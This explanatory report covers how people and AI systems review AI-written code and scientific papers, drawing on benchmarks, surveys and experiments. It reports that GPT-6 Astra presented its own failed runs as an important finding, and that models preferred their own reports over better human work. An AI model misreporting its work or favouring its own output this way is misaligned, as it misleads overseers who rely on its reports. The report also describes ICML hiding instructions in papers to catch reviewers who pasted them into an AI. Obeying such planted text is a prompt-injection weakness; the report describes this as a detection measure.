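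Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, tracked people's eyes as they read patches labelled as human- or machine-made. As Khojah and colleagues describe it, eye jumps again stayed about the same length, but reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they thought a machine had made the patch. Focusing on the tests is sensible if a person wrote them, but a coding agent often writes both the code and the tests. If the agent has misread the task, the tests may contain the same mistake as the code and pass.

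Other experiments with labels have had mixed results. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises two. Huang and colleagues found that 37 students accepted changes labelled as machine-written slightly less often, but the supposed author was an automatic repair tool that predated modern AI models. Tang and colleagues had 28 students check and repair real AI-generated code, and those who knew its origin put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the same students were unreliable at recognising AI-written code without help, so reviewers who would check such code more carefully may need a label to identify it.

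Butler and colleagues found no such effect at Microsoft, where a note that AI had helped write the code changed neither the engineers' ratings nor the number of comments they wrote. The engineers may have been used to AI, since 98% of them wrote code with it themselves. Some may also have overlooked the note, which was a plain sentence in the description of the change. But the engineers rated identical code as better, easier to read and more secure when it was attributed to a senior engineer.

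Practitioners describe a much stronger reaction to AI-written code than most of these experiments found. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, which draws on the same 239 practitioners as Rahman and colleagues' study of review costs, about 65% said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones, and 44% said they would block an AI-written change if they still had doubts at the end of a review. Only 19% said they would block a human-written change in that situation. Some of that caution may show up in practice. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments over AI-generated code than over human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers checked the AI-generated code more carefully or that it had more to correct.

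A reviewer who doubts the code may still approve it if objecting takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Labelling data is much simpler than reviewing code, but a code reviewer faces a similar choice, because approving takes one click and objecting means writing a paragraph to explain what is wrong.

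### Is plausible-looking code harder to review?

Programmers often say that AI's mistakes are hard to spot because its code looks right. Careless human programmers tend to leave signs such as confusing names, inconsistent layout or half-finished comments, which reviewers can use to decide where to look. If an AI model's code is equally tidy whether or not it does the task correctly, reviewers don't have these signs to guide them.

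Research on the predictability of code gives some support to this idea. Researchers train a simple statistical model on a large body of code and measure how well it predicts each new token, a word or symbol, from the ones before it. The average surprise over n tokens is

$$H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(t_i \mid \text{preceding tokens})$$

A token the model gave a 50% probability adds 1 bit of surprise to the sum, and one it gave a 0.1% probability adds about 10. Earlier studies found that buggy human code tends to be more surprising than correct code, so a reviewer who stops at odd-looking lines should find some of the bugs. But AI models write code by choosing likely tokens, and Improta and colleagues cite work by Jesse and colleagues showing that simple bugs from code-completion models can be just as predictable as the correct versions. Looking for odd lines would not help a reviewer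 find such bugs.

Code that is predictable to a statistical model doesn't necessarily look right to a person. Cotroneo and colleagues found that the older models were more likely than people to leave in unused code and debugging commands, visible signs of carelessness that should make a reviewer more careful. The AI functions were also shorter and had fewer branches. If complexity makes people accept more mistakes, as Singh and colleagues found, those functions should be easier to review than human ones, at least one at a time.

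A game developer in Khojah and colleagues' study said that strangely complex code from a person probably had a reason behind it, but that similar complexity in an AI-written function seemed suspicious. People may therefore check some AI code more closely than human code that looks the same.

If AI's faults really are harder to see, a falling fault rate could be misleading. Suppose that reviewers find 80% of obvious faults and 20% of plausible-looking ones:

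| 100 changes | Obvious faults | Plausible-looking faults | Total faults | Escaped defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| AI-written | 3 | 12 | 15 | 10.2 |

The AI-written changes have a quarter fewer faults, but slightly more of them get past reviewers. Nobody knows whether real AI-written code has this mix of faults. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) finds that studies most often report functional bugs, where the code does the wrong thing, and stability bugs. But a functional bug can be obvious or almost invisible, so these categories don't show how many bugs a reviewer would miss.

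Experiments that put different labels on the same code can't settle the question either, because they test attitudes to AI and the claim is about the code. A direct test would use real faults that people and coding agents had made on the same tasks. Researchers would remove any sign of who wrote each change, match the changes for length and fault severity, and count the faults reviewers found in each group. Butler and colleagues had hundreds of professional reviewers, but they planted faults in every piece of code except the AI-written one.

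## Can AI reviewers make up the shortfall?

An AI reviewer can start reading a change within minutes of its submission, and a company can run as many copies as it will pay for. The company He and colleagues studied already uses AI reviewers on most pull requests. Reading time is no longer scarce. AI reviewers can make up for missing human review only if they find the faults that busy people overlook and their comments save more work than they create.

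### How an AI reviewer works

Early AI reviewers read little more than the changed lines before commenting. Current ones are agents that can open other files, search the project and run programs first.

Yang and colleagues recorded how ten models reviewed code changes. Each agent received a copy of the whole project, the proposed change, and the author's title and description. If the change fixed a checkout that subtracted a discount twice, an agent would typically start with the changed lines and the project's history. It would then search for other code that uses the discount function and open those files to see how they rely on it. It might also run the checkout with two discounts on one order. Finally, it would list its findings, most serious first.

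Reading and searching made up 75% of the agents' steps, and running code only 8%. Some bugs are hard to find without running the code. Claude Opus 5, the best model in the study, tested a change to the video downloader yt-dlp by fetching about 25 archived web pages and running the new code on them. The code found a video's identifier on only two of the nine livestream pages tested. Opus 5 also kept looking for bugs for longer than other models. Half of its runs lasted at least 35 steps, compared with 17 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

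Few people will read a long list, so the order of the findings matters. The models ranked them well, placing 89% of the correct findings in the top three.

### How many known bugs they find

Earlier tests usually compared an AI reviewer's comments with those of human reviewers, so an AI lost marks for finding something they had missed. Yang and colleagues instead built CRBugBench, a set of 1,800 review tasks based on bugs that people had confirmed.

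The researchers took 1,000 of the tasks from 98 popular public projects. Half of these contain a bug that a human reviewer pointed out and the author fixed before merging. To find them, the researchers sampled from 1.4 million review discussions and had a language model discard comments about style and other minor matters. For the other half, they used each project's history to find the change that last touched the lines a later bug fix replaced, and had a language model check whether that change had introduced the bug. The remaining 800 tasks came from two very large private codebases at one company.

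The agent sees the code as it was before anyone fixed the bug, and nobody tells it there is one. Three models from different companies then vote on whether any of its findings describes the known bug. On a sample of 40 reviews, their verdicts agreed almost perfectly with the researchers'. The researchers also checked 40 of the bugs and judged that 37 were real and detectable, so a few tasks are probably impossible.

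Opus 5 placed the known bug among its five highest-ranked findings in 71.9% of the public tasks, a measure called recall within five comments. Opus 4.6, which is five months older, reached 47.7%. Each review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those that people noticed only after merging. The 64.2% matters more for a team that is short of reviewers, because people had missed those bugs before merging.

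Averaging the two kinds of bug at different cut-offs gives:

| Comments counted | Opus 4.6 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 36% | 42% |
| Top 3 | 47% | 63% |
| Top 5 | 48% | 72% |
| Top 10 | 48% | 77% |

The newer model does better partly because it writes more. Opus 4.6 listed about two findings per change and Opus 5 about six. Someone who reads only the first comment would notice a small improvement. Reading all of them would reveal many more bugs, but there would be almost three times as much to read.

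Performance fell by as much as 25.5% on the private code. The private codebases averaged over 100,000 source files, compared with about 3,000 for the public projects. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the public code, and this difference explains about a fifth of the performance gap. The models' training data may also have included some of the public projects' later fixes, which isn't possible for the private code. A company with a large, old codebase should therefore expect worse performance than the headline figure.

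### Which bugs they miss

Across the six strongest models, the agents opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on that file in 80.2%, but they correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. They would therefore benefit more from better judgement than from better searching.

After adjusting for other differences between tasks, Yang and colleagues found that agents' odds of detecting a bug were about 2.6 times as high if it was visible in the changed lines. Agents did worse on large changes and on those that mixed several kinds of file. They also did worse on bug fixes, perhaps because they focused more on whether the fix worked than on what else it might break. They were better at detecting severe bugs than minor ones.

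Agents can also rely too heavily on the author's account of the code. In a task from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, the description and a code comment both explained what a condition was meant to do. The condition did something else, but every model accepted it. In a task from the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it. This could matter more as agents write more of the changes, because they can describe code confidently even when the description is wrong.

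### False alarms and undiscovered bugs

Recall doesn't measure how many comments are wrong. In 100 reviews, Opus 5 would write about 630 comments, of which roughly 77 would identify the known bug. Yang and colleagues didn't grade the other 550 or so, which could describe unrecorded bugs, be trivial complaints or be mistaken. If an author needs two minutes to check each comment, checking all 630 would take 21 hours.

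Every task in CRBugBench also contains a bug, unlike many ordinary changes. Suppose one change in five has a serious fault, and an AI reviewer finds 72% of these faults but raises one false alarm per change. In 100 changes, it would give about 14 correct warnings and 100 false ones. An author who learned to ignore its warnings would miss the correct ones too.

Code authors ignore many AI comments. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, they adopted 16.6% of AI agents' code suggestions and 56.5% of human reviewers'. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites earlier work in which about 60% to 70% of AI comments remained unresolved. These figures don't measure how often AI comments are wrong. An author may ignore a correct comment because it is trivial, because they solved the problem another way, or because a program is easier to ignore than a colleague.

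Accuracy appears to be part of the problem. About 35% of Newman and colleagues' respondents said that AI comments were inaccurate at least half the time, and 54% said that the comments missed important problems that often.

CRBugBench also leaves out any bug that nobody has found yet. Opus 5's recall was about 80% for bugs human reviewers noticed and 64% for those they missed, so it may be lower still for bugs that neither reviewers nor users have noticed. But the benchmark also gives an agent no credit for discovering such a bug, and AI tools have found plenty of faults in curl that years of human reading had missed.

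### When people and AI review together

Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the public bugs. Half the tasks came from bugs that human reviewers had caught, so the human share is 50% by design. Opus 5 found 64.2% of the other half, which adds 32.1 percentage points. The calculation assumes that people would find just as many bugs if they knew an AI was checking too.

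If that were true, AI review could make up for much of the lost human attention. In the earlier example, a team's busy reviewers missed 39 faults after AI tripled the team's output. An AI reviewer that found 64% of those would leave 14, not far above the 10 that escaped before the increase. If it found only 40%, as it might on private code, 23 would escape. Both figures hold only if authors fix every fault it correctly reports.

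Human reviewers tended to be better at catching bugs that made code hard to maintain, and agents at catching severe bugs and reliability problems. Some of this difference may come from how the researchers collected the bugs, since users who report faults after a release seldom complain that code is hard to maintain.

The best reason to doubt that people would keep looking as hard comes from an older experiment. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez et al., 2024), 29 developers reviewed small programs containing planted problems. They did some reviews from scratch and started others from a review by ChatGPT, using GPT-4. In a third group of reviews, they started from a supposed AI review that the researchers had prepared themselves, which listed every planted problem.

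Developers working alone found a median of 50% of the planted problems. ChatGPT's reviews identified 42% on average, and developers who started from those reviews also found a median of 50%. They would have found about 71% if they had caught half of what ChatGPT missed, but they mostly stayed near the lines it had commented on. Their reviews covered 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for developers working alone.

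Starting from ChatGPT's review didn't save the developers time or make them more confident. Their final reviews reported an average of 11.8 problems instead of 7.7, but the additional ones tended to be minor. Even the developers who received the complete list took about as long as those working alone, because they had to understand and check each item.

The experiment was small, and most of the planted problems affected maintainability. GPT-4 was also a much weaker reviewer than current models. If people accept most of an AI's list and add little, a better list gives a better result, and developers given the complete list usually reported all the planted problems. By that logic, someone who relied entirely on Opus 5 would find about 72% of the public bugs. That is much better than 50%, but it makes no use of the person's ability to find the rest.

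Newer trials show that extra AI output can slow reviewers down. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a tool Meta tested in late 2024 that writes the code change a reviewer has asked for. Reviewers who saw these fixes felt responsible for checking them and took longer. Total time in review, including the author's work, rose by 3%, which could have been chance. Meta then showed the fixes to authors but collapsed them for reviewers, and found no slowdown. Yang and colleagues also describe a 2025 study of 4,335 industry pull requests, in which developers acted on many AI comments but changes took longer to close on average.

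Public projects appear to have reviewed code faster after adopting AI reviewers. In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) followed 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 projects as the projects moved from human review to early AI reviewers and then to agents. In projects that adopted AI gradually, the time to a decision fell from 8.5 to 6 days per thousand changed lines. In those that took up agents quickly, it fell from 10.4 to 5.9. Times didn't change significantly in a third group, which had relied heavily on the early AI reviewers.

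Dividing by the number of lines probably exaggerates the gain. A one-day review works out to 10 days per thousand lines for a 100-line change, but only 5 for a 200-line change. If AI has made changes longer, the measure improves even when no author gets an answer sooner. Reviews involving agents did tend to cover larger changes.

A faster decision doesn't mean a better review. In most of the reviews that agents started or that involved several agents, an agent summarised the change and a person replied with one short comment. In one case, the person couldn't reproduce the bug but thought the change looked reasonable, and the project merged it.

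Zhong and colleagues conclude that quality did not improve along with speed, but they had no count of bugs. They looked instead for six warning signs in the review process, such as a wait of more than two days or a change of more than 500 lines. At least one sign appeared in 69% to 76% of human-only reviews and 78% to 94% of those involving AI. Most of the difference comes from a rule that flags a change if its reviewer has covered at least half of the author's pull requests. An AI reviewer that reads every change will always trigger this rule. Relying on one reviewer is risky if it has a blind spot, but the higher rate of warning signs isn't evidence that more bugs got through.

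Reviewing some changes faster doesn't guarantee that more get merged either. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that the merge rate for bot-written pull requests reviewed by GitHub's Copilot was 21.5% lower than for pull requests without a Copilot review. The rate may be lower simply because the bots' changes were worse.

In Newman and colleagues' survey, 78% of reviewers said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% said it had reduced it. Similarly, 68% said AI had made their reviews faster, and 11% said slower. Yet people who used AI more, or saw more AI comments, reported no less difficulty keeping up with incoming changes. Those who had used AI for review at all reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't.

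This doesn't show that the tools fail, because the people with the longest queues have the most reason to try them. One interviewee had built a review agent because incoming changes could have filled eight hours a day. If AI cuts one reviewer's weekly load from 20 hours to 12, that reviewer still has more to do than a colleague who has five hours of reviews and doesn't use AI. Reviewers who never use AI can also benefit when colleagues run it on their own changes before asking for a review. Only 1% of respondents had no experience of AI review, so the survey had almost no comparison group.

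The survey makes it unlikely that AI review has solved the problem at this company. Nearly all respondents had some contact with it, yet 56% said keeping up had become harder, while 22% said it had become easier. The high ratings for quality are also limited evidence, because people can't easily notice bugs that both they and the AI missed. 46% of respondents worried at least half the time that relying on AI had made their own review insufficient.

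### Do two reviewers miss the same faults?

A team could also use a second AI reviewer to check what the first one missed. If each misses 30% of the faults and their misses are independent, both miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). If they miss exactly the same faults, both still miss 30%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. When both have the same miss rate m, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

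$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

With m at 30%, this gives:

| Correlation between misses | Faults both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 0.25 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 30% |

Misses can be correlated even if the reviewers have nothing in common. Suppose half of the faults are easy and any reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and any reviewer misses 50%. Each reviewer misses 30% overall. Two reviewers working separately would both miss 13% of the faults, rather than the 9% expected if their misses were uncorrelated, because the same faults are hard for both.

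AI models also seem to share some mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and those from the same developer. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong answers. Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, which are very different from code review.

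*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 30 pieces of work, made up of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, with 150 planted errors in total. Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the material, found 56 errors when it reviewed the work in a fresh session. A second fresh review by Claude found only 8 more, while using GPT-5.4 from OpenAI for the second review found 29 more. Claude's first review and GPT-5.4's review missed 65 of the same errors, compared with about 54 expected if their misses had been independent, a correlation of about 0.3.

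Using a different model therefore helped, but that model was also a better reviewer. GPT-5.4 found 64 errors on its own, while Claude's two other reviews found 37 and 29. When Song compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews, the mixed pair's advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. The counts are also uncertain, because nobody checked the program that matched comments to errors. It compared keywords with Korean descriptions, and 20 of Claude's 30 first-round reviews were in English, so it may have missed some of Claude's correct findings.

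Yang and colleagues found no advantage from mixing models on CRBugBench. GPT-5.6 Sol alone achieved 57.3% recall within five comments. Combining three of its reviews into one list raised this to 60.8%, and combining reviews from three different models gave 59.8%. Each approach cost about three and a half times as much as one review. Telling a single agent to report more of what it found raised recall to 62.7% and cost slightly less.

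These results can fit with Song's, because Song counted every error that appeared in either review. In CRBugBench, another agent merged the reviews into a short list and may have discarded correct findings. A second model can therefore find more errors without giving the author a better list.

### When a model reviews its own work

AI products often review changes that they wrote themselves. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million agent-written pull requests in public projects and found AI reviews on 248,641 of them. In 208,145 cases, the same product, usually Copilot, had written and reviewed the change.

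One concern is self-preference, a model's tendency to favour output that resembles its own. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) discusses earlier evidence of this in models that judge other models' answers. On GitHub, however, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that Copilot, Devin and Amazon Q wrote 58% to 65% more comments, on average, when reviewing changes written by the same product. This doesn't show that they were stricter, because a few changes with very many comments produced most of the difference, and the changes weren't matched for size or difficulty. A product may also use different models to write and review code, and the researchers had no record of which changes contained bugs.

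*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on 116 programming puzzles. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions, then reviewed both their own and the other's. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to return either the original program or a corrected one. Hidden tests then checked whether the returned program worked.

| Author | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken |
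|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 83 | 104 | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 98 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 96 | 3 | 13 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 106 | 3 | 3 |

GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own 33 failures, so a model can catch many of its own mistakes. Claude fixed 26 of the same 33, but its advantage may have come entirely from being the stronger programmer rather than from being a different model. The two reviewers did equally well on Claude's ten failures.

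False alarms did more damage than self-preference. GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Claude's 106 correct programs and fixed only 3 of the wrong ones. A reviewer that improves weak code can make good code worse, because good code has fewer errors to fix and more working parts to break. In ordinary review, an author could reject a bad suggestion, and tests would catch some of the damage. Those safeguards matter more if a company lets one agent apply another's corrections automatically.

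The puzzles also specified exactly what each program should do, which many pull requests don't. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer from a different model family will share fewer of the author's errors but still can't check code against an intention that nobody has written down. If an AI reviewer notices that the online shop's checkout lets customers combine two discounts, it can't tell whether that is a bug unless someone has recorded whether the shop allows it.

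## Can people still check papers and proofs written by AI?

A reviewer can run the code in a pull request, but can rarely repeat the work behind a scientific paper. Peer reviewers, usually unpaid experts, have to judge a paper from its text, its figures and any data the authors supply. But a program can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language.

### The load on peer review

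Machine-learning conferences, which publish much of the research on AI, were struggling to find reviewers before AI could write papers. NeurIPS, one of the largest, received 1,678 submissions in 2014, 9,467 in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, the last figure according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Submissions grew faster in percentage terms before 2020 than after, so much of the reviewing load comes from the field's popularity. ICLR, another large conference, has recently grown more steeply, from about 11,600 submissions for 2025 to about 19,500 for 2026.

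IntuitionLabs, a firm that summarised the 2025 NeurIPS conference, counts about 20,500 reviewers and 1,663 area chairs, who weigh the reviews and recommend a decision. That is about 13 papers per area chair and, if each paper gets four reviews, about four per reviewer. Conferences recruit many reviewers from the people who submit papers, so, like a software company, they gain reviewers when more people write but not when the same people write more.

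Extra volunteers are hard to find. NeurIPS (2026) invited 1,021 people, mostly from past lists of its best reviewers, to assess proposals for its 2026 workshops, and 353 agreed.

Reviewers also disagreed a lot before AI. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) recounts that NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. Each time, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The conference accepted roughly a quarter of submissions in those years, so if the committees had chosen at random, each would have rejected about three quarters of the papers the other accepted. The committees agreed more often than they would have by chance, but acceptance was already weak evidence that a paper was good.

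### How much of the writing is AI's?

It is easier to estimate how much AI text a large collection contains than to tell whether AI wrote a particular paper. Weixin Liang and colleagues did the former in 2024 by looking at how often certain words appeared in conference reviews. If a share α of the text comes from AI, a word w should appear with frequency

$$P(w) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{human}}(w) + \alpha\,P_{\text{AI}}(w)$$

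Suppose that "meticulous" appears in 1 in 1,000 human sentences and 10 in 1,000 AI sentences. If it appears in 2.5 in 1,000 sentences of the new reviews, then α, the share of sentences written by AI, is about 17%. Liang and colleagues used many words at once and estimated that AI had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for several conferences held after ChatGPT's release.

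Later estimates are higher. In November 2025 Pangram, which sells an AI-text detector, ran it on all papers and reviews submitted to ICLR 2026. The detector classed 21% of the 75,800 reviews and 1% of the 19,490 papers (199) as entirely AI-written. Among reviews for the 2022 conference, which predate ChatGPT, it classed none as entirely AI-written and about one in a thousand as lightly edited by AI.

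If the detector wrongly classed one human text in a thousand as entirely AI-written, which is a pessimistic assumption, it would be wrong about roughly 76 of the 15,900 reviews it flagged, or 0.5%. It would also be wrong about roughly 19 of the 199 papers it flagged, or 10%. A detector can therefore be accurate enough to measure a trend without being accurate enough to justify rejecting a paper. Other detectors have done far worse. In a 2023 test by Liang and colleagues, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native English speakers.

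AI-written text doesn't mean that AI did the research. A chemist may run every experiment herself and have a chatbot improve her English. Detectors can also miss AI text that someone has rewritten, and they can't detect when an agent did the analysis for a paper that a person wrote.

### New rules for authors and reviewers

In 2026, ICML, a third large conference, found a more reliable way to catch reviewers who used AI. Some reviewers had agreed not to use it at all. The organisers hid instructions in the papers that told any AI reading them to include two particular phrases in its review. They caught about 500 reviewers who had broken the agreement and rejected 497 papers connected with them. A person is very unlikely to write both phrases by chance, so there should be few false accusations. But this method catches only people who give the file to an AI and don't notice the odd phrases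 in the review it writes.

Other rules punish poor reviewing whether or not AI was involved. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* describes a 2026 pilot in which an area chair who repeatedly submits very poor assessments may have their own papers rejected or be banned from taking part. Such penalties give people a reason to review carefully but don't increase the time they have for it.

arXiv, the website where many scientists post papers before peer review, has volunteer moderators but no referees. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting surveys of other research and opinion papers unless a journal or conference had already reviewed them. It was receiving hundreds of surveys a month, which AI had made quick to produce. In January 2026 arXiv also stopped treating a university email address as enough for a first-time author, who now needs an established author to vouch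 for them. Like the rules in open-source projects, these measures reduce the moderators' work by giving outsiders more of it.

### Do reviewers notice planted errors or AI authorship?

Medical journals tested their reviewers with planted errors long before AI could write a paper:

| Experiment | Reviewers | Planted errors | Average share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues, 1998 | 203 | 10 major | 34% |
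| Godlee and colleagues, 1998 | 221 | 8 | about 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues, 2008 | 607 | 9 major | about 29% |

In the experiment by Baxt and colleagues, 68% of reviewers didn't realise that the paper's results failed to support its conclusions. Schroter and colleagues trained some reviewers, but this helped only slightly.

These detection rates are much lower than the two thirds or more that Fagan reported for code inspections, though the errors aren't comparable. A reviewer who finds one fatal flaw may also stop looking and recommend rejection, so the average understates how often review would have kept a bad paper out. Still, several reviewers can easily miss the same serious error, and there is no reason to expect such errors to be easier to find in AI-written papers.

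People are only moderately good at recognising AI authorship. Catherine Gao and colleagues gave reviewers a mix of real medical abstracts and ones invented by an early version of ChatGPT. The reviewers identified 68% of the invented abstracts and mistook 14% of the real ones for fakes. They knew that some were fake, which a journal's reviewers normally don't.

In 2025 the company Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its AI system to an ICLR workshop, with the organisers' permission. The reviewers knew that some submissions might come from AI, but not which ones. One of the three scored high enough for acceptance, and the company withdrew it as planned. Workshops accept a far larger share of submissions than main conferences, so this was an easier test.

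References that don't exist are a more obvious sign of careless AI use, and reviewers miss those too. GPTZero, another company that sells a detector, checked the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and confirmed at least 100 invented references in 51 of them, although several people had reviewed each paper. A false reference needn't mean the results are wrong, and only about 1% of the papers had one. But anyone could have caught these errors by looking up the references, and a program can do that more cheaply than a scientist.

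### What 45 scientists found in human and AI reviews

AI can also review papers. The AAAI conference gave all 22,977 papers in its 2026 main track an AI review in addition to human reviews. Human reviewers' verdicts are inconsistent, so Kim and colleagues assessed AI reviews by asking experts to judge individual criticisms, instead of comparing the AI's verdicts with human ones.

The researchers chose 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals for which both the original submission and the human reviews were public. Three AI agents, running GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, reviewed the same original versions. The agents could open the supplementary files and the authors' code and search the web, except for the publisher's site, where they might have found the human reviews. Then 45 scientists who worked in the papers' fields spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms on whether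 each was correct, whether a correct one mattered, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

| Reviewer | Correct | Average importance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Passed all three tests at the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92% | 1.39 | 92% | 48% |
| Worst human | 79% | 1.30 | 90% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 1.61 | 97% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 1.53 | 97% | 53% |
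| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 1.56 | 90% | 50% |

For each paper, the scientists picked the best and worst human reviewers. All three AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human, but their correct criticisms tended to matter more. Only GPT-5.2 clearly beat the best human on the share of criticisms that passed all three tests.

That share favours reviewers who make few criticisms. Each AI could make at most five, while human reviewers averaged almost nine. In the raw ratings, the best humans' criticisms passed all three tests 544 times, compared with 259 times for GPT-5.2's and 244 times for the worst humans'. The best human therefore gave an author about twice as many fully useful comments as GPT-5.2, along with many more minor ones. The five-criticism limit explains part of that gap. In a later automated comparison, raising the limit to fifteen let the newer GPT-5.4 match 42% of the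 best human criticisms instead of 27%, with no loss of accuracy.

The scientists also knew which reviews came from AI. Kim and colleagues had told the AI reviewers, but not the human reviewers, to attach quotations to each criticism, which may explain some of the difference in evidence.

Human and AI reviewers each caught things the other missed. About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and experts judged 82% of these correct. The AIs were good at tedious checks, such as finding statistical mistakes, contradictions between sections and bugs in the authors' code. For a physics paper, GPT-5.2 compared an equation in the text with the algorithm and the code, and found that readers couldn't tell which version the authors had run. The expert who rated this criticism said that reading code would take too long to do regularly.

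Together, the three AIs raised only 46% of the human reviewers' criticisms, although they commented on the same parts of the paper 83% of the time. They were weak at judging what a field considers normal. One told particle physicists to publish material that research groups at CERN usually keep private. Another complained that an air pollution study hadn't corrected a known bias, when the paper included an equation to correct it. AI reviewers also repeated one another more often than humans did. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of criticisms from different reviewers of the same paper. Both criticisms made the same point in about 21% of pairs from two AIs, compared with about 3% of pairs from two humans.

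These results support adding one AI reviewer to a human panel more than replacing the panel. They don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many faults the 82 papers contained. Because all the papers were eventually published, the study also can't show whether AI reviewers would recognise a worthless one.

Someone must still check the AIs' criticisms. The scientists took about seven minutes per rating, counting both ratings when two experts rated the same criticism separately. At that pace, checking the dozen or so criticisms that three AIs write about one paper takes about an hour and a half. Two experts agreed 86% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but only 60% of the time on how much it mattered.

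### Can AI judge which research is good?

If AI could reliably pick out the best work, people would have much less to read. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) tested this by asking the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent papers to rate research ideas that AI had developed from their work, and 6,749 responded. Automated judges, including leading models, agreed only weakly with the scientists. A small model trained on the scientists' ratings improved on the leading models by up to 27% and was about as consistent with the ratings as human peer reviewers are. AI can therefore learn scientists' tastes, but scientists tend to prefer ideas that resemble their own, so the trained model may undervalue unusual work.

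AI models may also favour their own work. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own staff's jobs and graded the results by hand. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October 2026 round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing experiments and writing short research reports. Each model had one attempt, no human help and roughly the information a new employee would get.

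The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that this still left a lot for people to do, because someone would have had to find and fix the remaining mistakes. In one experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra limited answer length so tightly that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A reader who saw only the write-up might have believed it.

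Epoch published a second round in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Again, no model met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of standard tests. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. When they compared their own output with better human work, they preferred their own.

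A research group that lets a model both write reports and choose the best ones could therefore discard human reports that are better. Epoch's study is small and reflects one organisation's standards, so it can't show how common this is. The result is consistent with Copilot leaving many comments on its own code, because a model can find many faults in its work and still rank it first.

### What a proof checker guarantees

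For a mathematical proof, people can leave the judgement of correctness to a proof checker, a program that confirms mechanically that each step follows. Lean is the best known. Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even:

1. A person or an AI writes the claim in Lean's language, using exact definitions. A number is even if it equals k + k for some whole number k.
2. The author supplies a proof. If the two numbers are k + k and m + m, their sum is (k + m) + (k + m), so it is even too.
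3. Lean expands this into a complete chain of small steps. Even the reordering of k + k + m + m has to rest on a rule about addition that someone has already proved.
4. A small program at Lean's core, called the kernel, checks each step against the basic rules of logic, the definitions and earlier theorems. If one step fails, it rejects the proof.

If the kernel accepts the proof, the claim, exactly as written, follows from Lean's axioms (its basic assumptions). This is true however long the proof is, and even if its author was careless or trying to deceive, so a reader doesn't need to read any of the proof.

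Some risks remain, but people can check for them quickly. The kernel could have a bug, but it is small enough for experts to study, and they can also run the proof through a separately written checker. An author could add a false axiom or have Lean accept an unproved step for now. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, including any unproved steps accepted this way.

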